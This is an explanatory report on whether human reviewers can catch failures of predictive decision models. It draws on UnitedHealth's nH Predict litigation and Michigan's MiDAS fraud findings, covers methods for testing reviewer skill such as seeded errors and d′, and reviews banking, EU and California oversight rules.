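UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was only a guide. In a court filing, it also said that only medical directors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. At least one earlier case does not fit that description. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director had cited the model's estimate of 16.6 days in arguing that a patient named Walter no longer qualified. naviHealth issued the denial two days later. In what appears to be the same case, the patient entered the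 facility in June 2019 and lost coverage on her 17th day. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so the case does not show how naviHealth later treated UnitedHealth's own members.

### Did the model raise denial rates?

The best figures on denials are in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They come from UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, and cover prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care before the patient receives it. The table shows the percentage of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially refused.

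| Type of care | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 1.4 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 12.6 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 43.6 | 41.8 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7 | 50.9 | 69.2 | 83.7 |
| All three | 8.7 | 10.9 | 16.3 | 22.7 |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only slightly, from 7.3 per cent in 2019 to 7.6 per cent in 2022. Its denial rate for nursing facilities rose ninefold while naviHealth's role was growing, and 2022 was naviHealth's first full year of managing those admissions for the insurer.

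But these figures are weak evidence about nH Predict itself, because they count requests to enter a facility, whereas the reported targets concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealth also says that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, yet denial rates there rose by 28 and 30 percentage points, compared with 11 for nursing facilities. Something other than this model must have caused those increases.

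The model may still have influenced some admissions. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator using nH Predict to choose the best place for a patient to recover. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions. The group later said in a court filing that coordinators had not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which suggests they used it in some way before then.

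Other software may have contributed. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that identified which requests could be approved automatically and which needed a person to review them. Reviews became faster and denials rose. The company attributed the increase in denials to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If that is right, some of the extra denials corrected human mistakes.

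Managers can also push reviewers to deny requests without using a model to do so. At Humana, a rival insurer, the denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed how expensive these hospitals were. The Senate staff could not determine how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and other patients' families are suing UnitedHealth. In their original *Complaint* (2023), they allege that the company set the 1 per cent target to limit employees' freedom to depart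 from nH Predict.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families say the company used nH Predict instead.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over records of care coordinators' performance reviews, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. The company had argued that it should not have to disclose how it assessed coordinators, because they cannot refuse care. But pressure on coordinators can still affect care if they stop approving longer stays and send those cases to a medical director. UnitedHealth must also produce documents about the model's development and its review by the company's AI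 Review Board, but not the source code. The order leaves open whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

The two sides have since argued over whether the families should be compensated for overpaying for their insurance. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the "filed-rate doctrine", which can block claims over prices filed with a regulator. The families replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had waited too long.

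*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Even a verdict may not settle whether staff could challenge the model, because a doctor could sign every denial, as the contract promises, and still feel unable to disagree with the prediction.

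### Why a 90 per cent reversal rate is not an error rate

Potter explains that the widely reported 90 per cent error rate for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and refers to the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. The families also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

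People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Patients with strong cases have more reason to try, so the reversal rate would be too high an estimate for all patients. But some of the sickest patients may have strong cases and be unable to pursue them. An appeal can also succeed because a doctor sends records the first reviewer never had.

A random sample of denials isn't skewed by which patients choose to appeal. The US health department's inspector general examined a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's rules. By Potter's account, patients appealed about 12 per cent of denials in 2023 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. For every 1,000 denials, these figures imply 130 wrong decisions and at least 96 reversals. Insurers probably reversed some denials that had been reasonable on the original evidence, because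 otherwise roughly three-quarters of wrongly refused patients must have appealed, which seems too high. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years.

Neither number measures the model's accuracy. nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need to stay, so its error is the difference between that estimate and the number of days the patient needs. Appeal reviewers decide whether the patient meets Medicare's criteria. A prediction could be wrong by only one day and still contribute to a denial that the insurer later reverses.

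### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud. The state had been under budget pressure before then, with unemployment peaking at 15.3 per cent and the government cutting $3 billion from its spending between 2009 and 2011 (University of Michigan, 2024). The state laid off many of the agency's staff as it moved to computerised processing.

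For nearly two years, until August 2015, MiDAS issued fraud findings without human review. It also searched for fraud in claims from the previous six years. The state later acknowledged that 93 per cent of the unreviewed findings were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. There were about 50,000 findings in total, including some that people had reviewed, and the state had by then confirmed that more than 20,000 were false. That number rose as it examined more cases. Charette (2018) put the number of people wrongly accused at more than 34,000, and the University of Michigan puts it at about 40,000.

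The 93 per cent figure is the share of accusations that were false, not the share of honest people whom MiDAS accused. When fraud is rare, a system can reach that figure while wrongly flagging a much smaller share of honest claims. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of a million honest claims and correctly flagged 1,500 fraudulent ones, 93 per cent of its flags would be false. Such a system might still be useful if an investigator checked each flag before accusing anyone, but Michigan skipped that check.

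MiDAS seems to have worked mostly by applying fixed rules and comparing records, so it was not a predictive model in the usual sense. Northern Express (2025) describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while receiving benefits. She was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. Someone who earned $300 one week and $200 the next would report $250 for both, and neither figure would match. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. Claimants could also trigger an accusation by choosing "I needed the money" from a menu of explanations, according to the Sugar Law Center's *Michigan unemployment system designed to slow payments working all too well*. MiDAS may have used some statistical scoring too, but the state and its suppliers have refused to disclose the algorithms.

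Missing data made the errors worse. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the Detroit Free Press found from documents that MiDAS often accused people on incomplete information because of a fault in importing records. A predictive model with the same missing records could have made similar mistakes. An employee who phoned Martin's employer would probably have cleared up the mismatch in minutes.

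After a federal lawsuit, the agency agreed to review fraud findings and reverse them where necessary. A separate class action over seized wages and other assets, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, ended in a $20 million settlement, which the state's Court of Claims approved, according to the AI Incident Database. The settlement amounts to only $500 for each of the 40,000 people accused, though not all of them were eligible. Those affected waited nearly nine years for the settlement, according to the University of Michigan.

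### How reviewers lose their influence

STAT's reporting on naviHealth is the main evidence that penalties discourage overrides. Under the target it describes, extending a stay past the model's predicted date counts against a coordinator, but sending a patient home too early on that date does not. The Senate report also mentions these performance goals, but relies on press accounts for them. UnitedHealth has offered documents to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or refused, but this would not rule out pressure on coordinators. A better test would be whether coordinators extended fewer stays after the target fell from 3 per cent to 1 per cent.

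The evidence on workload is weaker. The Senate staff found that another UnitedHealthcare tool, which points reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's file, cut review times by six to ten minutes. The shorter reviews could be harmless if reviewers had spent those minutes looking for the right page, but not if they had used them to notice things the tool left out. Potter describes a more extreme allegation that doctors at the insurer Cigna refused claims in batches at about one a second.

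naviHealth's staffing does not by itself show that its doctors were rushed. UnitedHealthcare refused roughly 74,000 requests for post-acute care in 2022. Divided among the 122 medical directors naviHealth had in 2026, that would be about 610 each, or two or three per working day. Their true workload was higher, because they also approved requests, decided when stays should end and worked for other insurers.

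Staff and patients may also have no way to report a pattern of errors. STAT's account suggests that naviHealth employees could raise individual cases but could not get the practice changed. In Michigan, Martin did not learn the details of the accusation against her until the end of an 18-month dispute, so she could hardly have known that thousands of others were in the same position.

UnitedHealthcare did look for patterns in its appeals. According to an internal email from January 2023, appeals and reversals were high for post-acute care. Employees discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal, and described the aim as making the correct decision earlier. The Senate staff suspected that the company was more interested in denials that patients were likely to contest than in wrongful denials generally. A system built that way would correct mistakes only for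 patients who were likely to appeal.

Firms can keep up all these pressures more easily when people outside the firm bear the harm. According to the Senate report, the average nursing-facility stay cost about $14,650 under traditional Medicare in 2022, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of care at home. An insurer that wrongly refuses the stay can save thousands of dollars, while the patient pays for it or goes without. CVS, another insurer, shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the change would have sacrificed too much in savings.

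Michigan's errors also looked like success, because each false accusation that the state collected on improved the agency's finances. The agency's fund of penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that officials were still saying in August 2015 that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud. Zillow's overpriced houses, by contrast, eventually produced losses that its managers could not ignore.

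## How can a firm test and maintain its ability to catch model failures?

A firm can test whether its staff would catch a model's errors by taking the model away and giving them cases that contain known errors. Airports run a similar test by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags, and the results help predict which screeners will find real weapons. Most other ways of maintaining reviewers' skills are still proposals or have worked only in experiments. None of them helps much if managers ignore what reviewers find, as Zillow's managers allegedly did.

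### Testing people without the model

Gan and Gan propose a test for one specific kind of error, because someone who is good at spotting inflated incomes may be poor at spotting inflated house valuations. A lender testing for inflated incomes first works out what evidence, such as bank statements, its underwriters would still have if its income-checking software failed. It then has them check new files without the software, some sound and some with inflated incomes. If real examples are too rare, the lender can use seeded errors, which are known errors planted in files it has otherwise verified.

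The files should resemble those that underwriters would face if the model failed. Models often fail because the work has changed, so a test on last year's ordinary applications would probably be too easy.

The lender also has to count false alarms, since an underwriter who rejects every file will catch every inflated income. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", takes account of both rates:

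d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.282 for 90 per cent and −1.645 for 5 per cent. Someone who is guessing will flag good and bad files equally often, which gives a d′ of 0. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a team needs a d′ of 1.645 to detect half of the errors and 2.926 to detect 90 per cent.

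In Gan and Gan's model, the d′² values of independent sources of evidence add together. One of their simulated firms detects 50 per cent of errors without its automated check and 91.1 per cent with it. These rates correspond to d′² values of 2.71 and 8.96, so the check adds 6.25. The firm can then test the check alone on the same cases. If the check's own d′² is well above 6.25, staff may be deferring to it instead of adding their own evidence, or both may be relying on the same clues. Repeating this test on recent cases can reveal a silent failure of the check, because its own d′ will fall.

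A small test can give a misleading estimate of skill. With 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, the standard error of this firm's d′ is about 0.25, so if the firm measured a detection rate of 50 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be from 31 to 69 per cent. A test of this size could distinguish a team that catches half of all errors from one that catches 90 per cent, but it could not detect a gradual loss of skill from one period to the next. Using 400 clean cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the low false-alarm rate.

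The main drawback is the staff time required. If each file takes 20 minutes, 200 files take about 67 hours, so many firms would have to divide the files among a team and measure the team as a whole. Gan and Gan have not yet tried their method in a firm.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

Retraining staff after a model fails cannot improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to help, so a firm that needs one unit of skill must start the outage with 1.372 units.

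At the same rate of loss, the simulated firm that detects half of all errors without its check would detect about 41 per cent by the fourth period. To detect at least 50 per cent throughout the outage, it would have to start at about 60 per cent.

The reserve a firm needs grows quickly as training takes longer. If new training first helped after 12 periods, the firm would need to start with 3.19 units. It could hold less if some trainees were about to qualify, or if checking cases by hand during the outage slowed the loss of skill. A firm can estimate the training delay from how long past trainees took to become competent. Estimating the rate of skill loss is harder and requires repeated tests. Even a firm that knows both numbers may not pay for the reserve, because a good model makes extra skill less valuable on ordinary days.

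### Accepting more false alarms

According to Gan and Gan's formula, a team with a d′ of 1.645 detects 50 per cent of errors during an outage if it accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and 78.9 per cent if it accepts a rate of 20 per cent.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how costly errors are. If 1,000 files contain ten errors, the team would catch about three more errors but wrongly flag about 150 more sound files. At $100 to clear each false alarm, every extra error caught would cost about $5,100. That is worth paying if a missed error costs the lender $10,000, but not if it costs $1,000. The lender also has to know that the model has failed and have enough people to clear the flags. These figures come from the formula, not from a real outage.

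### Planting errors in everyday work

The best field evidence on seeded errors comes from airports. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something and immediately learn whether the system had added a threat. The system measures their performance and gives them practice with threats they would otherwise almost never see.

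Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed nearly 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of finding it.

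Screeners did better on the projected images than in the covert tests, so someone who detects 90 per cent of the images will probably find fewer than 90 per cent of real threats. The researchers had no usable data on false alarms and so could not calculate d′. Because the study had no comparison group working without the system, it does not show that projected images made anyone a better screener.

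It takes many images to score one person fairly. Buser and colleagues suggest a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images per screener. A typical screener saw 345 in six months. An underwriter who reviewed 20 files a day, with errors planted at the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, would need about a year and a half to see 214 planted errors. A lender could get useful results sooner by pooling its underwriters' scores.

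A firm also has to keep replacing its planted errors. Detection rates at the airport rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they had begun to recognise the images. As more screeners approached a perfect score, it became harder to tell the good ones from the very good ones, and by the last six months, measuring their performance with a reliability of 0.8 required 324 images.

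Such programmes can also decay without anyone deciding to end them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Transportation Security Administration had turned off threat projection on some new X-ray machines for long periods because the software was incompatible. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 per cent of airports submitted no results, although a few of these may have had no flights. Local managers used the scores to decide who needed training, but the agency did not analyse them for national trends.

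When a contractor repeated the agency's covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than they had in tests run by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports had struggled to find testers whom screeners would not recognise. A lender will also overestimate its underwriters' skill if they can recognise planted files.

### Do planted errors make people better or just more suspicious?

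People miss more errors when errors are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their d′, a measure of how well they could tell whether a target was present, did not reliably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

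A test in which half the files contain errors may therefore measure people's ability to tell faulty files from sound ones (d′) reasonably well but overstate how many errors they would catch in their normal work. Feedback can make the problem worse, as the shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because this kept confirming that targets were rare.

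Planting errors makes them less rare, which should make reviewers more willing to flag a case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested this on young volunteers who searched simulated images for targets. In one condition, two people checked each image independently, as in Australian breast screening. In the other, one person checked each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that all contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4 to 44 per cent.

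In the more realistic of two experiments, the added images increased both detection and false alarms, with no convincing gain in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial, but their volunteers were not radiologists. Chen and Howe also cite two studies in which cervical-cancer screeners and baggage screeners improved their d′ after short bursts of frequent targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment that tested seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

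Reviewers who are more willing to flag cases can benefit a firm if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. But if their d′ has not improved, the firm could get the same result by telling them to flag more. Planted errors also test only the kinds of failure that someone has thought of, and the firm must remove them before they affect a customer.

### Judging a case before seeing the model's answer

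Reviewers are less prone to automation bias if they commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues showing that this reduces over-reliance, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also lists it as an effective method. But according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the participants in the Buçinca experiment made decisions about nutrition, so professional reviewers may respond differently.

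Having reviewers work through each case in full before they see the model's score uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. A lender could limit the extra work by doing this for one file in 20. It would then have a continuing record of how well its underwriters judge files unaided, and could count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the score.

The same idea can be useful in meetings. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party recommends that participants write down their views before a discussion, so that they are not swayed by the first number anyone mentions.

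### Override logs and random checks

An override log records the model's output, the reviewer's decision and reason, and, once known, the outcome. The firm can use it to find errors that reviewers keep correcting and fix them in the model. Such a log might have helped Allegheny County's call workers trace the faulty risk scores to the software.

Someone also has to be responsible for investigating the log. The working party cites NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, a $125 million spacecraft lost in 1999 because one piece of software used American units and another expected metric ones. At least two navigators had noticed discrepancies, but others dismissed their concerns.

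The evidence for keeping logs is mostly advice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist question about whether human judgements that differ from the AI's are used to update the system. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes ten ways to organise work around AI that predicts when machines will need maintenance. Specialists can interpret the AI's output together and refine the rules for improving it, but Herrmann does not test whether this catches more errors.

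Retraining a model directly on overrides is risky, because if they are mostly noise, the model will learn the noise. It is safer to wait for outcomes where they exist. Staff also need to be able to disagree with the model without being punished, or the override log will be almost empty. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) proposes that AI systems should not penalise users for rejecting suggestions, but at naviHealth the reported penalties came from managers' targets, which software design would not fix.

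Even an honestly kept log leaves out every case where the reviewer agreed with a wrong answer. People tend to look for mistakes when a result surprises them, a habit the working party calls asymmetric error checking. The working party illustrates it with the physicist Richard Feynman's story about measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's early figure was slightly too low. Later researchers looked for errors when their results were far above his and checked less carefully when the results were close, so published values took a long time to reach the correct one.

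A simple remedy is to check randomly chosen decisions, including those that look normal, but the sample must be large enough. Suppose a lender approves 10,000 loans a year and a fault has affected 2 per cent of them. If it checks one approval in 1,000, it has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing any affected loans. If it checks one in ten, it can expect to see 20. At 20 minutes a file, the larger sample would take about 330 hours a year.

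### Keeping some cases for people

A firm can also set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without the model. Jansen and colleagues found that an algorithm had a 10.2 per cent advantage over people on car loans. With the same advantage, a lender that gave 5 per cent of its applications to underwriters would lose about half a per cent of its profit, in addition to the underwriters' pay.

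In return, the underwriters would get regular practice. The lender could also find some of the model's mistaken refusals by having the model score the same applications in the background and tracking the borrowers whom underwriters approved but the model would have turned down.

Nobody knows how much unaided work staff need to stay able to catch model failures. Gan and Gan suggest a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent hands-on practice like the law already requires of airline pilots and reactor operators. They would set the minimum by testing how much practice staff need to reach the required detection rate. Anyone who fell below the minimum would work under supervision before returning to normal duties.

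Job rotation can provide this practice without a separate team. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to limit fatigue and dependence on AI. However, the firm must then maintain two ways of working, and people may be slower just after changing tasks. The baggage screeners studied by Buser and colleagues changed positions about every 20 minutes, rotating among four, so frequent rotation is practical in at least some jobs. The study did not measure how rotation affected their skill.

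Gan and Gan describe an experiment that could show whether practice preserves the ability to catch errors. A firm would introduce a model to its teams in random order and test every team repeatedly without it. It would also give randomly chosen teams extra training. If those teams kept their skill while the other teams' skill declined, the firm would have good evidence that the training was worth paying for.

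### Challenger models and checks that use no model

A challenger model is a second model that scores the same cases as the main model for comparison. Once built, it can check every decision at little extra cost. It can expose a coding fault in the main model, and it can also expose drift if its developers fitted it to newer data. But it will not reveal an error in data that both models share, and when the models disagree, someone has to work out which is right. The working party supports using different models but does not report a trial of challengers at an insurer.

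Sometimes a cruder check is more useful because it does not depend on a model's estimate of probability. Suppose an insurer covers £500 million of property in one valley, and its model puts the chance of a flood destroying everything at one in 10,000 a year. The expected loss is £50,000 a year, which looks harmless. Adding up the insured property shows that the insurer could lose £500 million if the model is wrong about the probability.

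The working party also suggests reverse stress tests, in which a firm looks for the least extreme event that could ruin it. Ford's design reviews are loosely similar. Another suggestion is to rehearse the partial or total loss of a model, as pilots practise manual landings. The drill takes staff away from their normal work but could show whether they still have the data, authority and time to act without the model. The working party does not report testing either idea.

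### The insurers' scorecard

The working party's scorecard is meant to combine many of these risks into one number. An insurer scores itself from 0 to 5 on each of ten factors, where 5 is the worst. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and divides by five, which gives a total between 0 and 100. The table shows the working party's example of a fictional insurer in two successive years.

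| Factor | What the insurer measures | Weight | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Share of data that is first-hand and reliable | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Data granularity | Share of data without the level of detail the model needs | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Model diversity | How evenly results depend on different parts of the modelling | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Model shopping | Share of models chosen for scientific merit and fitness for purpose | 9 | 3 | 2 |
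| Model market | Share of models or methods with fewer than three suppliers | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Autopilot | Share of key figures that arrive too often for review | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Asymmetric error checking | Chance that someone carefully checks a normal-looking decision | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Control of modelling | Share of the process under effective, documented control | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk diversification | How evenly the insurer spreads its business across risks | 14 | 3 | 4 |
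| Market competition | Share of business in markets where prices can fall far below the technical price | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | | **61.6** | **57.8** |

The insurer's total improves by 3.8 points, but the arrival of new model suppliers accounts for 4.4 points. Without that change, the total would have worsened to 62.2. The insurer has become no better at checking normal-looking decisions, and its control of the modelling process has got worse. Only three factors, with a combined weight of 22, directly concern whether anyone reviews or controls the model's output. A firm that wants to know whether it can catch errors would learn more from those three scores than from the total.

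Completing the scorecard costs less than testing staff, and it may prompt useful questions about where a firm's data and models come from. But the working party has not shown that high-scoring insurers have more model failures. It warns against using the scorecard to compare companies or make decisions, because people would start managing the score instead of the risk. For example, an insurer could improve its autopilot score by producing reports monthly instead of weekly, even if nobody read them.

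## What do regulators require, and does required human oversight work?

Most rules on predictive models require a competent person to check the model or its decisions. Few require proof that this person could still do the job without the model. US rules for nuclear reactor operators come closest, because they require a minimum amount of recent practice and an annual test. The main banking and AI rules have no similar requirement for underwriters or claims reviewers. Little evidence exists on whether required oversight works, and much of it is discouraging.

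### Challenging the model at US banks

From 2011 the main US standard for banks was the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guiding principle of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which means expert criticism that can get a model changed and depends on "incentives, competence, and influence".

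The guidance also suggested judging influence by looking for cases where a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of what its validators found. Validators are the staff who check that a model works as intended. If they had reported 30 problems in five years and the bank had fixed none, they would have had little influence, however well qualified they were.

The regulators put less trust in criticism from a model's everyday users, who are less likely to question an error that benefits them. An underwriter paid a bonus for each loan has little reason to complain about a scorecard that approves too many. The regulators therefore also wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business line.

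Banks were also supposed to record why staff overrode a model and track how the overrides turned out. If overrides were very common, or consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revising. The regulators warned that a credit model could go wrong without anyone noticing at first if the bank changed how it assessed borrowers. Rajan and colleagues described the same problem in subprime mortgages. Because defaults take a long time to appear, the regulators recommended "early warning" measures that start soon after a bank introduces a model.

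On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, including the need for "organizational standing and influence to effect any change". But it sets no minimum frequency for reviewing a model, and its monitoring section does not mention overrides.

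The Federal Reserve also states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if a bank manages its models so badly that it breaks the law or becomes unsafe.

The agencies defend this lighter approach by arguing that a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. Reviewing a harmless model every year also takes up staff who could be examining a dangerous one. However, a bank that wants to save money can now stop analysing its overrides without expecting criticism for that alone.

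SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) stated that the agencies would soon request information about how banks use AI, including these systems. That request was still planned as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

### What the UK adds

Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, sets out more detailed expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), also called SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. It applies to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their required capital with their own models, but not to insurers. An amendment in April 2026, shown in the regulator's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), changed only one paragraph, on permission to use such models.

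| | US, 2011 (SR 11-7) | US, 2026 (SR 26-2) | UK, 2023 (SS1/23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What challengers need | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and influence | Expertise, independence, standing and incentives |
| Overrides | Record the reasons and track the results | No specific expectation | Analyse how well adjustments perform |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's risk tier |
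| Status | Replaced in April 2026 | Current, but no criticism for non-compliance alone | Current |

A named senior manager at each UK firm is responsible for managing model risk, which the regulator suggests may include "ensuring sufficient resourcing". Internal auditors should check that validators have the necessary experience, expertise, standing and incentives. If a bank let its best validators go, its auditors would have a specific reason to report it.

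SS1/23 also covers overlays, the kind of adjustment that Zillow allegedly made to its house prices. A bank should justify each overlay, set criteria for reducing or removing it, and show results with and without it. Zillow is not a bank and these expectations did not apply to it. If it had followed them, its managers would have seen the algorithm's price separately from the overlay and had to decide in advance what would make them stop adding it.

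In both countries, regulators' expectations about skill mostly concern validators. A bank could dismiss every veteran underwriter and still have an excellent validation team. That team might detect a rise in missed payments across thousands of loans, but it would not know that one appraisal was inflated. Under both the US guidance of 2011 and SS1/23, validators should be familiar with the business that uses the model, so a bank might benefit from moving some of its former underwriters into validation.

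### A competent person over each decision

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that score individuals' credit, screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits, but not systems that price houses or forecast demand.

Article 14 of the Act is mainly about design (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Developers must build high-risk systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing them must be able to override the output and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a firm that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

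Loan consultants at the German bank that Strich and colleagues studied could not overrule CleverLoan. The Act would require someone at such a bank to have that power, but not necessarily the consultant who knew the customer.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how people stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would check that these people could cope if part of the system became unavailable. A lender could appoint an underwriter with 20 years' experience who has not judged a loan unaided in the last five.

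These duties do not apply to lenders yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for credit scoring and the other listed uses as 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls this delay the most consequential change. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

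The amendments do not rewrite Article 14 or Article 26, but the Commission may limit Article 14 for some products where other EU law already gives equal protection. The amendments also weaken a separate duty on all firms to improve their staff's understanding of AI. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), firms need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

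*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act puts too much responsibility for automation bias on developers. Developers can add a warning to the screen, but the firm using the system decides how many cases each reviewer handles and whether disagreeing with the system harms a reviewer's career. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. It is much easier for a regulator to check that a warning exists than to show that a reviewer ignored it.

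The Act's strictest oversight rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, a firm or public body cannot act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person would catch 60 per cent of false matches working alone, 16 per cent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 40 per cent get through when the second person copies the first.

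### California's rule for health insurers

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically.

California's law would have stopped a fully automated system like Michigan's if that system had judged medical claims. It would do less about the pressure that journalists described at naviHealth, because a doctor's signature does not show what targets the staff had to meet. The law may not apply to the naviHealth cases anyway, because they involved Medicare Advantage plans, for which federal law overrides many state rules.

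Regulators can easily check whether a doctor is licensed, which is an advantage of this kind of law, but a licensed doctor may still have too little time to read the file.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Gan and Gan describe US rules that require nuclear reactor operators to keep practising after they qualify. An operator keeps an active licence only by working at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of operator duties under supervision before returning to normal work. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

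The shifts alone would be weak evidence of skill, because an operator might spend most of them watching an automated plant run normally, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The annual test and the simulated emergencies give operators practice in the parts of the job that don't come up on a quiet shift.

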